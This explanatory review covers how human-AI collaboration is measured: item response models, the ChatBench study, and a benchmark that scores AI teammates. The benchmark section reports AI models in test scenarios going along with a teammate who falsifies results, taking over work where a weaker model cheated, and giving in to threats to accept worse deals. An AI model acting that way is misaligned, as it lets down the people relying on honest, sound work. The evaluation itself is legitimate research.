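Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, the chance rises to 73% for a person one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a person two units above it.

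The method estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together, so it can compare people who answered different questions. Someone who gets six hard questions right may receive a higher ability estimate than someone who gets seven easy ones right. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same idea to compare AI models tested on different benchmarks.

Separating the ability to collaborate from the ability to do the task also changes how we judge improvement. If help from an AI system adds one unit to everyone's ability, a person with a 50% chance of succeeding alone rises to 73%, and a person with a 90% chance rises to 96%. Both gained the same amount of ability, but judged by raw scores, the first person would seem much better at using AI, because they gained 23 points and the other gained only 6.

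The reliability of the estimates depends on the data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that results from AI benchmarks often look different from results from human tests. For example, an exam may have thousands of candidates and fifty questions, while a benchmark may have thousands of questions and fifty models.

### ChatBench

To separate the two abilities, researchers need answers to the same kind of question from people alone, AI alone and both together. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected such data in *ChatBench* for 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used AI benchmark.

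Participants recruited online answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They received $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. A random half answered each of the nine questions on their own before consulting the chatbot. The researchers also had each model answer every question 50 times by itself.

The models' solo scores depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. A model's accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points when it had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 points when it could reply freely. Even with free replies, solo scores exaggerated the difference between the models. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when each worked alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama, or 5 points higher if they had answered on their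 own before using the model.

How hard a question was for people and for the AI system separately also wasn't enough to predict how well they would do together. Predictions from a formula that used both solo accuracies correlated with the joint accuracy at only 0.55 to 0.63.

The conversations help explain this. In just 34% of them, the person copied the question more or less exactly, got an answer and submitted it. Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people got wrong with its help. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Many people had asked a related question or left out information the model needed. These figures are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

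AI still helped more often than it harmed. People who answered before using the chatbot then corrected 54% of their wrong answers with it and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Chang and colleagues also used the conversations to train a simulated user. Before training, it made too few mistakes, and its accuracy on new questions had a correlation of about 0.4 with real people's. Training raised the correlation to about 0.64, which still leaves a lot of real behaviour unexplained.

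### Two abilities for each person

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied an extended item response model to data from 667 of these participants. It estimates each person's solo ability θ and collaborative ability κ, along with the capability of the AI system and the difficulty of the question. In simplified form, with a slope of 1, the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are

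alone: θ − b

with AI: κ + α − b

where α stands for the AI system's capability. Suppose that two people face a question of difficulty 1, with an AI system whose α is 1:

| Person | θ | κ | Chance alone | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| S | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |

R and S do equally well with the AI system, but S has less skill at the task. In this version, κ includes any knowledge that helps a person work with AI, such as enough mathematics to spot a wrong answer. A high κ therefore indicates good collaboration only if it is high compared with other people who have the same θ.

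After adjusting for people's ability and the questions' difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. People who did worse when working alone gained the most, though stronger people still did best overall.

These gains are over people working alone, so they show augmentation, not synergy. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* gives solo scores of 56% for people, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. The 29-point gain with GPT-4o is an adjusted estimate, and GPT-4o's solo score depends on how researchers ask the questions, so adding 29 to 56 doesn't show that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. When Chang and colleagues let GPT-4o reply freely, people using it did worse than it did alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%,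 so the evidence for synergy is stronger with the weaker model.

### Evidence that the abilities differ

Riedl and Rosas report that a model with separate solo and collaborative abilities for each person predicted the answers better than a model with a single ability, which suggests that the two abilities are distinct. The models differed by 50.9 on the measure of predictive accuracy, about five times the standard error of 10.2.

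People who gained a lot on questions the AI system could solve alone also tended to gain a lot on questions it couldn't (correlation 0.80, interval 0.53 to 0.96). If some people had gained more only because they copied right answers more readily, their advantage should have disappeared on the questions the system couldn't solve.

ChatBench gives a reason to doubt Riedl and Rosas's argument that gains on questions the AI system couldn't solve must be mostly synergistic. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that people answered correctly with its help. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the person the right answer. A model may fail a question under one prompt and answer it easily under another, so some of these gains may come from drawing out answers the model could already produce. Drawing them out is still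 a collaborative skill, but it differs from working out together an answer that neither partner could have supplied.

The skill seems to involve taking the AI system's perspective. People who were better at working out what others know (theory of mind) had higher collaborative ability but not higher solo ability. Northeastern University reports that some participants wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation for a 12-year-old. Riedl and Weidmann also found that a person's perspective-taking varied from moment to moment, and that the quality of the AI system's replies varied with it.

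ChatBench sessions consisted of questions, confidence ratings, conversations and feedback, so the measure of perspective-taking probably came from how people wrote to the chatbot. If so, a message that leaves out the question would both lower the person's perspective-taking score and lead to a poor answer. A separate test before the task would be better evidence that the trait itself matters. Riedl and Rosas also report that people with no perspective-taking gained nothing from AI, but the interval for that estimate is very wide (−0.84 to 0.70) and includes a sizeable benefit.

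### Is κ a general ability?

A person may be good at using a chatbot for quiz questions without being good at collaboration in general. Each participant worked with only one AI system, so the data can't show whether people with a high κ would also do well with a different one. In a study by Weidmann, Xu and Deming, people who led human teams well also tended to lead AI teams well, which is encouraging. But those leaders collected and combined clues, which may take different skills from getting help with a physics problem.

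The estimates for individuals are also rough. People who went straight to the chatbot answered only three questions alone. If a person's true accuracy is 50%, a score based on three answers has a standard error of 29 percentage points, and one based on nine answers has a standard error of 17. Data from hundreds of people are enough to show that two abilities exist, but individual scores are too imprecise for an employer to decide which of two applicants collaborates better.

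Both AI systems date from 2024. A current model is more likely to ask for the missing question, which could make the user's perspective-taking less important. Longer projects could make perspective-taking more important, because the person has to keep track for days instead of minutes of what information the AI system has.

No independent team appears to have replicated the result. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a similar formula to predict whether real coding sessions with AI succeed, with traits of the user's behaviour in place of ability and traits of the task in place of difficulty. But the formula has no term for how well the person codes alone, so it can't separate ability to do the task (θ) from ability to collaborate (κ). A second analysis, of students who used AI while studying, had too few people to test its predictions on new cases.

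A stronger test would pair each person with several AI systems and several human partners, assigned at random, on more than one kind of task. If κ is general, a person's results with some partners should predict their results with the others, even after adjusting for θ.

### The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* measures how well people collaborate, while *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* measures how well AI systems do, using tasks designed to separate the ability to collaborate from the ability to do the task. Its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, released in late 2026, has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight dimensions of teamwork. The last column of the table below averages the published scores of five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at their default settings.

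| Dimension | The problem the model faces | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies a result and asks the model to go along | 100 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 96 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate doesn't realise that they hold the deciding fact | 88 |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83 |
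| Taking over | The model inherits work in which a weaker model cheated | 81 |
| Taking initiative | Something needs doing, but it is nobody's job | 73 |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 |
| Handling conflict | A teammate demands a worse deal and threatens to leave | 16 |

Each task has three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts. In the second, it works in a team and nothing goes wrong. In the third, a scripted teammate creates a problem. The score counts only the third version of tasks that the model solved alone.

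In one conflict task, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood, and the aim is to find the split with the highest total value for the two groups. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points. When the other group's leader threatened to walk away, the model accepted a 37-point split. Across all the conflict tasks, the five leading models found the best deal in 100% of runs when working alone, 84% with a reasonable teammate and 14% with a pushy one.

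The scripted teammate has a fixed set of lines. Other language models label each message from the model, for example as complying, challenging or hedging, and the label determines the teammate's next line. This keeps the pressure similar for every model while letting the teammate react. Any other teammates are live language models with private facts. Software checks the final result.

Gemini 4 Argon had the top score, 82.2 out of 100. At default settings, the 18 models scored 20 to 47 points lower when the team had a problem than when it worked smoothly.

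The benchmark also shows that models fail differently in conflicts and in tasks that need initiative. When models gave in during a conflict, they had objected at least once in 86% of runs. When they failed a task that needed initiative, they had noticed the problem in only 12% of runs. In one such task, a supplier announced that prices would rise by 9% on Monday, the day an absent colleague's £18,640 order was due to be placed. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same notice but protected only its own orders. A developer would need to train a model to hold its position in conflicts and to look for problems when a task needs initiative.

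### Does the design remove solo ability?

The models' different task sets could bias the comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 186 of the 240 tasks alone, and GPT-6 Astra solved 238. The tasks that more models failed alone also tended to be harder as team tests, so a weaker model may get an easier set.

The researchers checked this in two ways. They compared every pair of results using only the tasks that both had solved alone, and the higher-ranked result won in 271 of 276 pairs. They also fitted a statistical model, similar to the item response formula, to estimate how each AI system would have done on the tasks it missed. No result moved by more than one rank, and the largest change was 3.9 points. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on differences in the task sets.

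Solo ability can still affect the score in another way, because each model attempts the solo version only once. A model that solves a task half the time may pass that attempt, and the benchmark will then count the task even though the model might later fail it without any teamwork problem. The score in the smooth team helps detect this. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 there, while gpt-oss-120b, the weakest model, scored 65, so difficult teammates don't explain all of gpt-oss-120b's low final score of 19.

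A public index of general capability also accounts for 85% of the variance in models' teamwork scores. The researchers emphasise that models with nearly the same capability can differ by up to 11 points, as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 do. If the two models' errors are independent, the true gap is probably between about 6 and 17 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But 11 points is the largest gap among many possible pairs, so it is likely to be an overestimate. Teamwork seems to be partly separate from general capability, but much less so than the 11-point gap alone suggests.

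### What counts as a good teammate

Every teamwork score depends on someone's view of how a teammate should behave. In the conflict tasks, for example, a model gets full marks for the best deal, half marks for holding firm without reaching it, and nothing for giving in. Yet a manager who cares about results might prefer the model that gives in. The deals that models accepted after giving in were worth 93% of the best possible total on average. When models held firm, 24% of runs ended with no deal, and the deals they did reach averaged 90%.

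This choice affects which model ranks first. At default settings, Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6 Astra by 76.6 to 76.5. Without the conflict tasks, GPT-6 Astra would lead by about 85 to 83. Neither difference is large enough to matter, but the overall score alone doesn't show that the order depends on how one values compromise.

Scripted teammates also differ from real colleagues, who may get angry in an unexpected way, remember last week's argument or change their mind after a good explanation. The researchers compared some tasks with earlier studies of people, but the conditions rarely matched. In one task, three-person groups of students combined clues to work out who had caused a car crash, and 93% of 15 groups chose the right driver. The five leading models always did so when their teammate was cooperative. When the teammate went quiet, all 18 models together were right in only 20% of runs.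 The students weren't tested with a teammate who went quiet, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

The tasks last three to eight rounds of conversation, and software must be able to check the result. ChatBench's questions are shorter still. Neither method has yet measured collaboration on work that takes days and has no right answer, where partners may need to agree on a goal. The benchmark's researchers also say they have yet to test whether a high score predicts how much a model adds to other team tasks, beyond what its general capability would predict. Without that evidence, a company choosing an AI teammate should use the score to identify likely weaknesses to test in its own work.

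### Collective intelligence

An older line of research measures the ability of a whole group. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence, or *g*. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have a similar factor, which they called *c*.

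Woolley and colleagues assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five and gave the groups puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming tasks. They used factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden factors that could explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. The first factor explained about 43% of the variance in the groups' performance. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* notes that the first factor in tests of individuals typically explains 30% to 50%.

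*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that the factor also predicted results on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for a game of draughts against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design. Groups with a higher *c* took turns more equally in conversation, and their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The members' average intelligence was only weakly related to *c* (r = 0.15). However, many people score near the top of the eyes test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

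Other researchers dispute whether *c* is distinct from individual intelligence. The review *g versus c* covers 1,359 groups in 19 samples, only seven of which were independent of Woolley and her collaborators. Woolley's team reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt failed partly or completely. The studies rarely randomised task order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the correlations between scores.

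*High-performing teams* cites studies by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, while a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2%. A group with a high *c* is mostly a group of clever people if Bates and Gupta are right, but how the members work together matters much more if Woolley and colleagues are right.

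Unlike κ, *c* (if it exists) describes a group rather than a person, so researchers would still have to rotate members between groups to find out who is responsible for it. But a group's *c* covers many kinds of task, whereas Riedl and Weidmann estimated κ from one kind.

Researchers have begun to extend the idea to AI. *Superminds Test* (2026) applies it to societies of AI agents. Campagner and colleagues cite a theoretical model of collective intelligence in human–AI teams that is based on theory of mind. Neither shows that human–AI teams have a *c* factor.

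The dispute over *c* has a close parallel in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark. A single factor explains 71% of the variance in the models' eight teamwork scores, and only the conflict score moves in the opposite direction from it. The factor may mostly reflect how capable the models are in general, rather than a general talent for teamwork, because seven of the eight scores also rise strongly with general capability.

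The problem would be worse in human–AI teams. Suppose half of a study's teams have a strong AI system and half have a weak one. Teams with the strong system will probably do better on every task, so factor analysis will find a common factor even if all the teams collaborate equally well. To look for a *c* factor in human–AI teams, researchers should therefore first give every team the same AI system, test the people alone on each type of task, and check whether a common factor remains after adjusting for their solo scores. They can then repeat the study with a different system to see whether the factor depends on the AI.
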